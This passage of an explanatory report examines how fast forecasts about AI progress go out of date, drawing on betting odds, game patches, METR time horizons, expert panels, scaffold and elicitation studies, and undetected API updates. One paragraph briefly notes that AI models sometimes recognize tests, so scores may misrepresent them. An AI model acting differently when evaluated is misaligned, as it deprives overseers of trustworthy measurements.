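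The effects on some teams were larger than the averages. One patch strengthened a character called Lucian and raised his teams' win rate by about 5 percentage points. Some teams that paired him with Nami, a character the patch hadn't changed, gained roughly 20 points. After a later patch, the best single predictor of whether a team had gained was whether it included Jinx, who was also unchanged. A forecaster who updated predictions only for the characters listed in the patch notes would have missed both effects. The exact sizes are uncertain because He and colleagues searched through many combinations, and the largest effects in such a search tend to be partly due to luck.

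According to their summary, patches also widen the gap between good and bad players, but the statistical tests for this narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. Players who had taken longer breaks between matches gained significantly more from patches. Even that result could partly reflect who chose to play after a patch and which characters they picked, since nobody assigned players to versions at random.

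No published study seems to measure betting odds before and after patches. The research covers prediction models and players' results, so how quickly esports odds recover is unknown. The only accounts of what bookmakers do in practice come from their suppliers. Goldin says that after a large patch even professional players can't tell which strategies will win, so Bayes Esports pauses its algorithms and sets odds by hand until play settles. Patches also make some old data useless. When Dota 2 added buildings called shrines and later removed them, the company had to create a bet on the first shrine and then drop it.

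SBC News' *Bayes Esports*, an interview with an engineer at the same company, adds that bookmakers often limit how much customers can stake until they understand a patch, and that some lose money while they learn. Others don't update their odds properly at all. Bayes Esports sells help with patches, so it has a reason to stress how hard they are to handle, and neither account gives figures. But limiting stakes is a sensible response to a change of unknown size, because bookmakers can do it on the first day, before they have any results to correct the odds with.

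### How far the comparison with AI holds

Bookmakers saw 26 results at Coors Field in less than seven weeks, whereas a forecast about AI in 2030 can be checked against only one result, years later. Few outcomes and slow feedback make it harder to notice that a judgment has become false, but they don't make it become false any sooner.

Tests of narrow capabilities are an exception. As long as the old model is still available, an evaluator can give it and the new model the same tasks, and so separate a change in the system from a change in the tasks. Bookmakers could not do this, because nobody could replay the 2001 baseball season with moist balls. Such tests don't help with predictions about what companies will do with AI, or about rare accidents.

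Bookmakers who were slow to lower their totals lost money every time the Rockies played at home, whereas an expert with an outdated view of AI usually loses no money by keeping it. Outdated judgments about AI therefore probably stay in use longer than outdated totals did. Even with money at stake, though, bookmakers took weeks to correct their totals in Denver.

AI companies announce most new models, so many changes have a public date. But companies can also update a service silently, and customers who put a model into a new scaffold rarely tell anyone. As with the humidor, people go on relying on the old judgment until they discover the change, although secrecy doesn't make such changes more frequent.

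The pace of change is a more serious difference, because forecasters need enough results between one change and the next to adjust. If the Rockies had altered their humidor every two weeks, bookmakers would have seen about six home games under each setting and could never have caught up. Forecasters who wait for their AI predictions to resolve are often in that position, because leading companies release new models within weeks of one another. Claims about the best available system therefore do go out of date faster.

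AI capabilities also tend to improve without falling back. Game publishers, by contrast, aim for balance, so they weaken characters that win too often and strengthen those that lose. Lucian, for example, was strengthened in one patch and weakened nine patches later. Home advantage in German soccer and scoring in Denver also moved back toward their old levels, so forecasters who had ignored the early results did well. An AI developer who learns of a weakness tries to remove it and has no reason to bring it back. A forecaster who dismisses a new model's surprising success as a fluke will sometimes be right about that model, but is likely to be wrong about its successor. A model's behavior is harder to predict than its capabilities, though, because retraining can make behavior better or worse.

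Finally, AI models sometimes recognize tests, as noted earlier, and developers can train models on tasks that resemble published tests. Betting on a baseball game has no similar effect on how the ball flies. A judgment based on a distorted test was wrong from the start, but the problem can also grow with time. If a newer model recognizes tests more often, a test that represented the old model fairly may be misleading about the new one.

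Because of these differences, the time bookmakers took to adjust doesn't tell us how long a judgment about AI will last. But the Coors Field case suggests that learning a company has retrained a model is a good reason to test it again, though a poor basis for guessing how much its behavior has changed. The scores in Denver were also far more informative than the count of unders, and the same should be true of AI tests that record how far an agent got on a task instead of only whether it finished.

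The League of Legends results apply to AI because an update can leave a system's average score unchanged while making it much better or worse at particular tasks. A customer who depends on one of those tasks has to test it, even if the company's release notes don't mention it.

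## How long past forecasts of AI progress lasted

Forecasters of AI progress see far fewer results than bookmakers do, but some give a number and a deadline, so later tests can show how long their forecasts lasted. A forecast can be out of date well before a published test contradicts it, because a new model may be in use for weeks before anyone publishes a test of it. Results should exceed a forecaster's median about half the time, so exceeding it isn't by itself a sign of a mistake. But if results exceed the median forecast for five years ahead within weeks, the forecast was probably wrong.

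### Time horizons and their revisions

Many of these forecasts are about time horizons. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure and found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

Forecasts use two versions of it, which are easy to mix up. METR models an agent's chance of completing a task as

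1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)ᵝ),

where *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the 50% horizon and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The chance is 80% when (*t* / *h*)ᵝ equals 1/4. If β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, and if β is 0.6, it is only a tenth. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours but an 80% horizon of little more than one.

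In January 2026, METR expanded its task set from 170 to 228 and increased the number of tasks that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31. This changed its estimates for existing models. GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. Most new estimates were within the old margins of error. But estimates rose for the strong models and fell for the weak ones, so the trend became steeper, and the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. This raised the implied growth over a year from a factor of 4.6 to a factor of 6.9.

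*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) fits a line that converts old horizons into new ones, using seven models that METR tested on both the old and new tasks. The slope is 1.206 on a logarithmic scale (95% confidence interval 1.021 to 1.390), so a doubling on the old test corresponds to growth by a factor of about 2.3 on the new one. A doubling time of 165 days on the old test therefore becomes 137 days on the new one, which means the change of tasks can explain most of the apparent acceleration. Comparing a 2025 forecast with a 2026 measurement without this conversion would count some of the effect of METR's revision as forecast error.

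The larger test did not last long either. On May 8, 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. None of the tasks was longer than 30 hours, and METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest.

Near the top of its range, METR's time horizon is not much use for settling forecasts, because small choices in the analysis change it a lot and it can fall when a model does better. When METR left out the tasks whose text is public, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to about 7. In another check, METR counted every task shorter than 15 minutes as solved, though the model had failed a few of them. The horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because without those odd failures the fitted curve could drop more steeply.

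Within about four months of its revision, METR's test could no longer be used to check some of the forecasts that depended on it. Its tasks could not have confirmed Cotra's January forecast of 24 hours by the end of 2026, even if that forecast had been exactly right.

### What the newest readings suggest

METR's November update added much longer tasks, and leading models such as GPT-6 Astra reached time horizons of about a work week. Faisal reports that horizons were doubling every 3.6 months, about half the doubling time that Kwa and colleagues found.

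The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied how METR's analysis treats human completion times, for instance by counting people's failed attempts. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but the horizons changed much more. A systematic error as large as the differences between the people METR timed would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

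With that caution, the November reading of a work week, or about 40 hours, can be compared with Cotra's two forecasts. Another six weeks of growth at the November pace would bring it to roughly 50 hours. Cotra's January median started from the long-run trend, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December, and added an allowance for faster recent growth. Her 80th percentile was around 40 hours. In March she raised her forecast to more than 100 hours. The January median was too low, as she said, but the March forecast looks too high by at least as large a factor. It may still turn out to be right, because newer models have come out since and the task set is different.

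Cotra also doubted that the measure makes sense for very long tasks. A team can usefully split up a month-long software project, but not a one-hour debugging job. If agents could also split up long projects, an agent that reliably finished 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of any size, and further doublings would mean little. She thought this probably would not fully work, because dividing up a six-month project well might take two months.

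### A forecast that was old before the survey closed

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is a monthly survey of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts). From April 20 to May 11, 2026, its members predicted the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The longest horizon measured when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a measurement of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos Preview.

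The experts' median is almost exactly what the old trend predicts. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours takes 1.18 doublings, and the year had 255 days left, so each doubling would take 216 days, or about seven months. METR had published faster rates in January. Its doubling time of 131 days since 2023 would have given a forecast of 5.8 hours, and its figure of 89 days since 2024 would have given about 11 hours. Those rates are for the 50% horizon, but METR says the two trends are very similar. The panelists may have reached 3.4 hours without using the old trend.

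Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in early April, before the survey opened, and no new model came out on May 8. METR says that an evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks. The baseline of 1.5 hours was therefore already out of date when the panelists first saw it. Panelists who followed the news could have known that a stronger model existed, but not its horizon. If the panel had started from 3.1 hours instead of 1.5 and assumed the same growth rate, it would have forecast about 7 hours.

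If the best horizon doubles every seven months, it grows from 3.1 to 3.4 hours in about four weeks. The forecast for the end of December would therefore have been overtaken in early May, counting from the announcement of Mythos Preview. This date is rough because a gap of 18 minutes means little when, as METR found, other reasonable curves can raise 80% horizons by up to 100%.

The panel's longer forecast was even more cautious. Asked when a model would first succeed on 80% of eight-hour tasks, the median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster said 2028. Going from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to 8 hours in 2030 implies a doubling time of roughly two and a half to three years, so progress would have to slow to a quarter of its old rate. The two medians may come from different people, so perhaps no single expert believed this. But plans built around 2030 could be years late, because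 the old seven-month trend, continued from the Mythos reading, reaches eight hours in early 2027.

Forecasts from an earlier wave of the same survey did worse. In November and December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% within weeks of the survey closing.

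GPT-5.2 solved five of the set's 15 problems, while the four best earlier models had solved one each. But those earlier models had together solved three different problems, so GPT-5.2 added only two to the total that some AI had solved. The question also counts the best score on any set, even if later sets are harder, so one lucky result can settle it permanently.

### The 2022 tournament

In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gathered predictions from 169 domain experts and superforecasters on 172 questions, including the future scores of AI models on MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). Participants also predicted when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems did in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get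 right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group assigned to the actual outcomes.

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The four outcomes were far from independent, because faster progress in language models in general makes every one of them more likely. Together they are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones. If they had been independent, the chance of all four happening would have been about 1 in 500 by the experts' figures and about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters'.

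The forecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines did. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate across the 38 questions that had resolved, so knowing the subject did not help much overall. The experts' advantage on AI may be real, but it depends on the same single surprise.

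Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The median of their forecasts was much more accurate, but it still showed no advantage over the rule. These comparisons cover all 38 questions, many of them about rare events or things that change slowly, where simple rules do well. Extending a trend is therefore a sensible starting point for an AI forecast, but it can fail when the trend is too old, as seems to have happened with the 2026 panel.

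These cases don't show how long forecasts last on average, because forecasts that fail early get more attention than those that still hold after two years. Most of the tournament's questions also haven't resolved yet, and the next group resolves in 2030.

### Small revisions and reversed ones

Forecasters can also revise their forecasts, but they may not revise them enough. In mid-2025, the expert panel estimated how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8 and agriculture is a 9. Nine months later, the Forecasting Research Institute asked again. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Over about the same period, the longest measured time horizon more than tripled.

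Individual answers moved much more than the averages. Forecasts rose by more than a point for 15% of participants and fell by more than a point for 11%. If those percentages are of the 264, that is about 40 people against 29. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would happen about one time in five, so the large changes are weak evidence of any common movement. Some of them may only mean that people gave a slightly different answer to a vague question.

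Small revisions may be reasonable, because forecasters have little reason to change their predictions when a horizon grows as fast as they expected. A software test also provides little information about how far society will have adopted AI by 2040.

The AI Futures Project, which published the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, moved its dates for highly capable AI later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. There were decent reasons for both moves. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, explains a similar shift to later dates. He had seen good arguments that very fast progress might bring 50% horizons of eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5 came out that month with a horizon of a little over two hours. The doubling time had shortened from about 185 days in 2024 to about 135, but very large training runs had not produced a very large jump. METR's January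 2026 revision raised its estimate for GPT-5 to about three and a half hours, still less than half of eight hours. Opus 4.6 then reached about 12 hours in February, which made earlier dates reasonable again.

Given enough forecasts, we can tell noise from under-reaction by looking at the direction of successive revisions. A forecaster who uses all the available evidence cannot predict which way the next revision will go, because the forecast would already include any predictable change. Repeated revisions in the same direction therefore suggest under-reaction, and revisions that keep reversing suggest over-reaction.

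The size of a forecaster's revisions is also informative. If the revisions are unpredictable, their squares, including the final jump to 0 or 1, add up to *p*(1 − *p*) on average, where *p* is the initial probability. For a forecast that starts at 20%, that average is 0.16. A forecaster who goes from 20% to 40% and back twice has already reached 0.16 before the event resolves. If that happens on question after question, the forecaster is reacting to noise.

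One reversal by the AI Futures Project is far too little evidence to show whether forecasters under-react to new information. The expert panels' record is better evidence, because their forecasts were too low in 2022, in late 2025 and in the spring of 2026. Repeated errors in the same direction suggest under-reaction, at least in forecasts of test scores a few months or years ahead. Forecasts of AI's effects in 2040 can't be checked yet.

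Some forecasters, however, overestimate the speed of progress. The AI Futures Project estimated in mid-2026 that progress had been about 70% to 90% as fast as in its scenario. By November, METR had found that capabilities at Anthropic had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, which led many people to move their forecasts earlier, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR's interval for the speedup ran from about 1.3 to 3 times, so the change could have been modest or very large.

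In the same mid-2026 update, the AI Futures Project gave less weight to time horizons, which it had used to predict when an AI company would rather give up its human programmers than its coding AI. Nobody could say what horizon that would take, or whether any would be enough. The forecasters now put most weight on how much AI speeds up programmers' work, which is closer to what they want to predict but harder to measure. Estimates range from 1.04 times in a METR study, which is probably too low, to 4 times in a survey of Anthropic's staff.

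### When the trend itself changes

In early 2026, people could conclude that progress had already sped up or that it was about to level off, depending partly on which curve they fitted. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models. The curve was steepest in June 2025, after which growth should slow. This kind of curve reaches half its final height where it is steepest. Leading models from around that time had horizons of 94 to 109 minutes on METR's old test, so the curve must level off at roughly 200 minutes.

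Claude Opus 4.5 had already reached 289 minutes on that test in December 2025, two months before Ge and colleagues published, but their data ended with a model from November. Opus 4.6 then scored several times higher. Their S-curve has held up less well than their general argument that a series of separate advances, each of which levels off, can look like steady exponential growth until the advances stop coming. They wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecast was and did not offer the S-curve as a rigorous forecast.

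In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested how well several curves predicted data not used to fit them. Three of its four capability measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. The paper attributed this to reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering. The expert panel opened four days later, and its median forecast still matched the rate from before the acceleration.

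An even sharper break appeared in pretraining loss, which outsiders could not see at the time. During pretraining, the main training run, a model learns to predict text. Its loss measures how poorly it predicts each next token on average, so lower is better. In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), a paper by OpenAI's chief scientist, reported the loss of 13 of the company's models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. The paper proposed that AI companies use the measure to compare models and set shared safety standards.

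In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to pretraining loss. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. In the nine months to November, it fell as much as it would have in about five years on the old trend. An outsider who extended the old line in January could have had no warning of the change, because OpenAI published the figures only after it happened.

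It is not yet clear whether forecasters should extend the new line. An anonymous commenter, gw (2026), argues in *gw's Shortform* that the trend broke because OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and a model from around March 2026 then combined two years of delayed research. If so, the steep fall should end once the company has caught up, but if AI is speeding up the research itself, the fall should continue. The next few models should help to decide between these explanations. Until then, a forecaster who commits fully to either the old line or the new one could be badly wrong.

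A fall in loss also may not bring an equal gain in what people can do with a model. After pretraining, companies improve their models with reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and training reinforces what works. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on this stage. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

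The opposite happened in 2026, when loss broke from its trend but two broad capability indexes did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Whatever the cause, a change in one measure is a reason to check the others before revising a forecast.

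### Can these measures support forecasts at all?

Some critics object to the measures themselves. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that successive doublings of an AI's time horizon are not equal steps, even though a constant doubling time suggests they are. He re-estimated the horizons of 26 AIs on METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes a human. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

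Models crossed most of that easy range between GPT-4 (under 4 minutes, in 2023) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (about an hour, in early 2025), so some of the growth in those years was easier to achieve than it looked. The objection doesn't apply to the fast growth since then, all of which has been above 30 minutes.

Costa doubts that the public record can support the more elaborate forecasts. Many of them predict capability from the computing power used in training, but only 7 of the 62 systems in his audit had both a public estimate of training compute and a METR horizon. None of the closed models from 2026 that he included had a public compute estimate. METR also supplied 52 of the quantitative results, or 73%. Because these results came from the same tasks and methods, agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among independent tests would be. If METR's tasks suit the way companies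 now train models, every forecast built on them has the same error.

The gap between tests and ordinary projects may matter more to people who use forecasts to plan work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolated 80% horizons with the figures OpenAI and Google reported for AI on their internal research. The extrapolations were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's, and the gap at OpenAI had grown between June and October.

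The comparison is somewhat unfair to METR, because Naam used horizons inferred from a general capability index rather than ones METR had measured. But METR's own update supports the same conclusion. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers, who judged none of them useful. A manager could forecast the time horizon perfectly and still be wrong about when AI will take over that kind of work.

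## Judging whether new training or tools overturn a capability estimate

A company can make an AI system much better at a task without building a new model. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed ways of doing this, such as giving a model a web browser, prompting it better or picking the best of several answers. They estimated that most of the techniques improved performance as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some as much as a more than twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning, a short round of additional training, typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

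Those figures come from a review of published results on early models. In newer experiments, effects have ranged from zero to more than 50 percentage points, depending on what changed.

### New scaffolds

In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested five models with three scaffolds. GAIA is a set of questions that require general-purpose assistants to browse the web, read files and reason in several steps. Each model was to try each of 53 easier and 86 harder questions three times with each scaffold.

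With the ReAct scaffold, a model alternates between reasoning and using tools until it has an answer. With the planner-actor-rater scaffold, the same model writes a plan, carries it out, then checks the answer and tries again if something is wrong. With planner-then-executor, the model writes a complete plan without any tools, then starts afresh and follows the plan.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the harder questions. It leaves out attempts that failed because of a software fault affecting Anthropic's models.

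| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-then-executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8 | 83.7 | 82.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3 | 74.4 | 71.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4 | 50.7 | 24.5 |

The choice of scaffold changed Opus's score by 28 points, but GPT-5.5's by only 6. With any one scaffold, the best and worst of the five models were 33 to 62 points apart, mostly because Haiku, a small and cheap model, did badly. The three strongest models were at most 21 points apart. Someone comparing those three could easily mistake a difference between scaffolds for a difference between models.

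The ranking changed too. A different model came first with each scaffold, although the leaders' confidence intervals overlap, so luck could explain which one won. Luck is unlikely to explain Opus's change of position, because it was 21 points behind GPT-5.5 with ReAct but level or slightly ahead with the other two scaffolds. Sonnet and Haiku came fourth and fifth every time.

The 28-point figure needs some caution because the tools also differed. ReAct had a web browser, while the other two scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor. Opus's scores differ by only about 1 point between the two scaffolds with identical tools, so it may have gained from the search tool and not from the planning. But switching between those same two scaffolds changed Gemini's score by 11 points and Haiku's by 26, in opposite directions.

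Counting the failed attempts as wrong answers shrinks Opus's gap to 14 points and puts GPT-5.5 first with two of the three scaffolds. The fault occurred after the software had trimmed old web lookups from the model's working memory, so it probably affected long attempts at difficult questions. Leaving those out would inflate the planning scaffolds' scores. The real gap is probably between 14 and 28 points.

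Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. This held for the three Claude models on the easier questions, where the gap fell from 25 points for the weakest model to 13 and then 3 for the strongest. The prediction failed on the harder questions, where Opus had the largest gap of all. Starace also ran every model with its reasoning mode off, so the gaps may be different with it on.

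Other scaffold changes have made little difference. METR (2026) found that Claude Code and Codex, the coding scaffolds that Anthropic and OpenAI offer their customers, did not give Opus 4.5 or GPT-5 longer time horizons than METR's own scaffolds. *Harness Engineering* (2026) mentions a deliberately minimal scaffold that reached about 74% on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of software tasks. It also cites an experiment that tested the parts of a scaffold separately. Long-term memory added 5.6 points and tools added 3.3, while a new system prompt (the standing instructions to the model) lowered the score by 2.3. A new scaffold is therefore most likely to overturn an estimate if it gives the model something it lacked, such as a tool or a memory.

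### More computing per attempt

Larger token budgets helped a lot on FrontierMath but hardly at all on SWE-Bench Pro, as described earlier. McFadyen and colleagues found the same contrast in other fields. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many subjects, raising the budget from 64,000 to 5 million tokens added about 12 points. On HealthBench, which tests medical answers, raising it from 16,000 to 10 million added 0.3 points. In a set of hacking exercises, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens, so their final scores are lower bounds on what they can do.

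An evaluator can check whether a score has leveled off by comparing the score at the full budget with the score at half of it. McFadyen and colleagues divide the difference by log₁₀ 2, or about 0.30, to get the gain per tenfold increase in tokens, and they count a result under 1 point as leveling off. If an agent solves 40% of tasks with 5 million tokens and 43% with 10 million, the rate is 3 / 0.30, or 10 points per tenfold increase. The 43% is therefore probably too low an estimate for anyone using a larger budget, though 100 million tokens wouldn't necessarily bring the score to 53%, because gains usually shrink as the budget grows.

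Some of the benefit comes from letting a model answer more than once. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated answers raised the score by 9 points without feedback, and by 25 when the software marked each answer right or wrong. Someone who uses AI because they don't know the answer can't give that feedback. They may not get even the 9-point gain, because a question counted as solved if any submitted answer was right, and they would have to know which one was.

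### Further training and better elicitation

Post-training can change scores more than any scaffold in Starace's experiment. *PostTrainBench* (2026) tests whether AI agents can post-train base models, which have only been through the main training run. The official post-trained versions of those models averaged 51.1% on the benchmark's tests. Three of the weaker agents produced models that averaged 7 to 9%, about the same as the base models or worse. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) describes a more successful run, in which Claude Code raised a model's score on grade-school math problems from 10% to 65% within four hours.

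Base models haven't learned to follow instructions or to present answers in the expected form, so these gains are much larger than a customer should expect from retraining a finished product. Further training can also be useless. Almost all the models that agents trained for *PostTrainBench* scored below the 25% expected from guessing on GPQA, a multiple-choice science test.

A higher score after training doesn't prove that a model has gained a new ability, as *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) points out. Training may only make the model do reliably what it could already do occasionally. Suppose that before training, a model solves a task in 2% of attempts. Someone who tries it five times will usually see five failures and conclude that it can't do the task. In 100 attempts, however, the chance of at least one success is 87% (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰).

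If a model rarely succeeds at a task and training raises its success rate to 60%, a customer who gets one attempt per task has a far better product. But an expert who said the old model "cannot" do the task was wrong even before the training, and running the old model 100 times would probably have shown it.

Better elicitation can produce large gains without any training. Pimpale and colleagues, cited by Starace, reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of SWE-Bench Verified with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot. Evaluators also put more effort into some models than others. For its original time-horizon study, METR spent two to three weeks of an engineer's time tuning scaffolds for two of the models and did less for the rest. An estimate from a quick test is more likely to be overturned than one from a careful test, because the quick test leaves more room for improvement.

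### How better tools overtook a trial of developers

In 2025, METR ran a randomized trial to find out whether AI made experienced programmers faster (Becker, Rush and colleagues, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025). Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in large open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. Each developer listed real bugs to fix and features to add, and estimated how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for each task. When they could, most used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

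Experts in economics predicted that AI would shorten the tasks by 39%, experts in machine learning predicted 38%, and the developers themselves predicted 24%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. Afterwards, the developers still believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time. They misjudged the effect of AI specifically, not their work in general, since their predicted times had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual ones.

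The experts' predictions were wrong from the start, but the trial's result went out of date later. "AI slows down experienced developers" was a fair summary of how these developers did with early-2025 tools. Becker and colleagues warned against generalizing it, because the developers knew their code unusually well and the AI was unreliable (the developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions). Becker and colleagues expected that more reliable models or better scaffolds could make the same developers faster. They also had early evidence that agents could often write the core of a solution but left out tests and documentation.

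METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI now shortened tasks by 18% for the original developers, with an interval from 38% shorter to 9% longer. For the new developers, it estimated a 4% reduction, with an interval from 15% shorter to 9% longer. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference for either group.

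METR thinks both figures are probably too low, because developers increasingly refused to work without AI. Some would not join the trial, and between 30% and 50% of those who did said they held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI.

If developers hold back only tasks that AI speeds up, a trial underestimates how much time AI saves. Suppose AI halves the time for 40% of a developer's tasks and makes no difference to the others. If all tasks take equally long without AI, it saves 20% of the developer's time. But if the developer holds back half of the tasks that AI speeds up, AI helps with only a quarter of the tasks left in the trial, which then measures a saving of 12.5%.

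METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged more developers. Some participants ran several agents at once and couldn't say how long each task had taken. One participant finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI.

The trial became a worse test as the tools improved. METR believes that developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much more. The refusals also suggest a larger gain, but they are weaker evidence than they might seem, because developers had also believed the tools were helping when the tools were slowing them down.

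Surveys are a poor substitute. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Looking back, respondents also estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when the first trial was measuring a slowdown. The groups differed, and value is not the same as speed, but the mismatch is still a reason to be suspicious of people's recollections. METR's own staff gave lower estimates than any other group, perhaps because they had the trial in mind.

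### Studies of models that are already old

Published research is often out of date in a more basic way, because it tests models that were weak by the standards of the time. Gringras and Salahshoor measured this with Epoch AI's capability index, which combines results from many tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method behind the index. It models a system's score on a test as

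1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))),

where *C* is the system's capability, *D* is the test's difficulty and *a* describes how sharply scores rise with capability. Epoch then rescales the results so that GPT-5 has 150 points.

On that scale, the best model tested in the median paper was 10.45 points behind the best one available at the time of testing. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 scores 7.9 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The gap between the tested and available models grew by about 4 points a year. In the first quarter of 2026, the best model a paper tested was still most often GPT-4o, which dates from May 2024.

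The size of the gap is uncertain because most papers don't give a test date. For those papers, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. Assuming no delay raises the median gap to 14.8 points, and assuming a one-year delay lowers it to 3.8. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a ranked model, the median gap was 3.5 points, though researchers who report the date may be more careful about which model they choose.

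Papers also leave out much of the setup. Of the full-text papers that tested models with a reasoning mode, 21% reported whether it was on. Of those that tested models able to use tools, 5.6% reported whether the models had any. Only 36 of 3,052 papers (1.2%) gave every setting that applied. That share rose from 0.6% in 2023 to 3% in 2026. Without knowing the original setup, a reader can't tell whether a new scaffold or budget differs from it.

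Gringras and Salahshoor found no significant difference in the strength of the models tested between papers with negative and positive conclusions, which suggests that papers reporting AI failures had not tested weaker models.

### Updates that nobody announces

Providers can change the models they host without telling customers. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a way to detect such changes for about 14 cents a year. A program asks the model for a single token and records the probabilities of the possible answers, which should stay about the same unless the model changes. The researchers checked 189 hosted models from ten providers every hour for more than four months and concluded that undisclosed changes were pervasive.

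Some providers don't reveal these probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) offers a method that needs only the model's text. It looks for prompts where two answers are almost equally likely, because even a tiny change to the model will then alter how often each appears. Both methods are too sensitive to show whether a change matters, since an alarm could mean a different model or only a small technical adjustment that leaves the quality of the answers unchanged.

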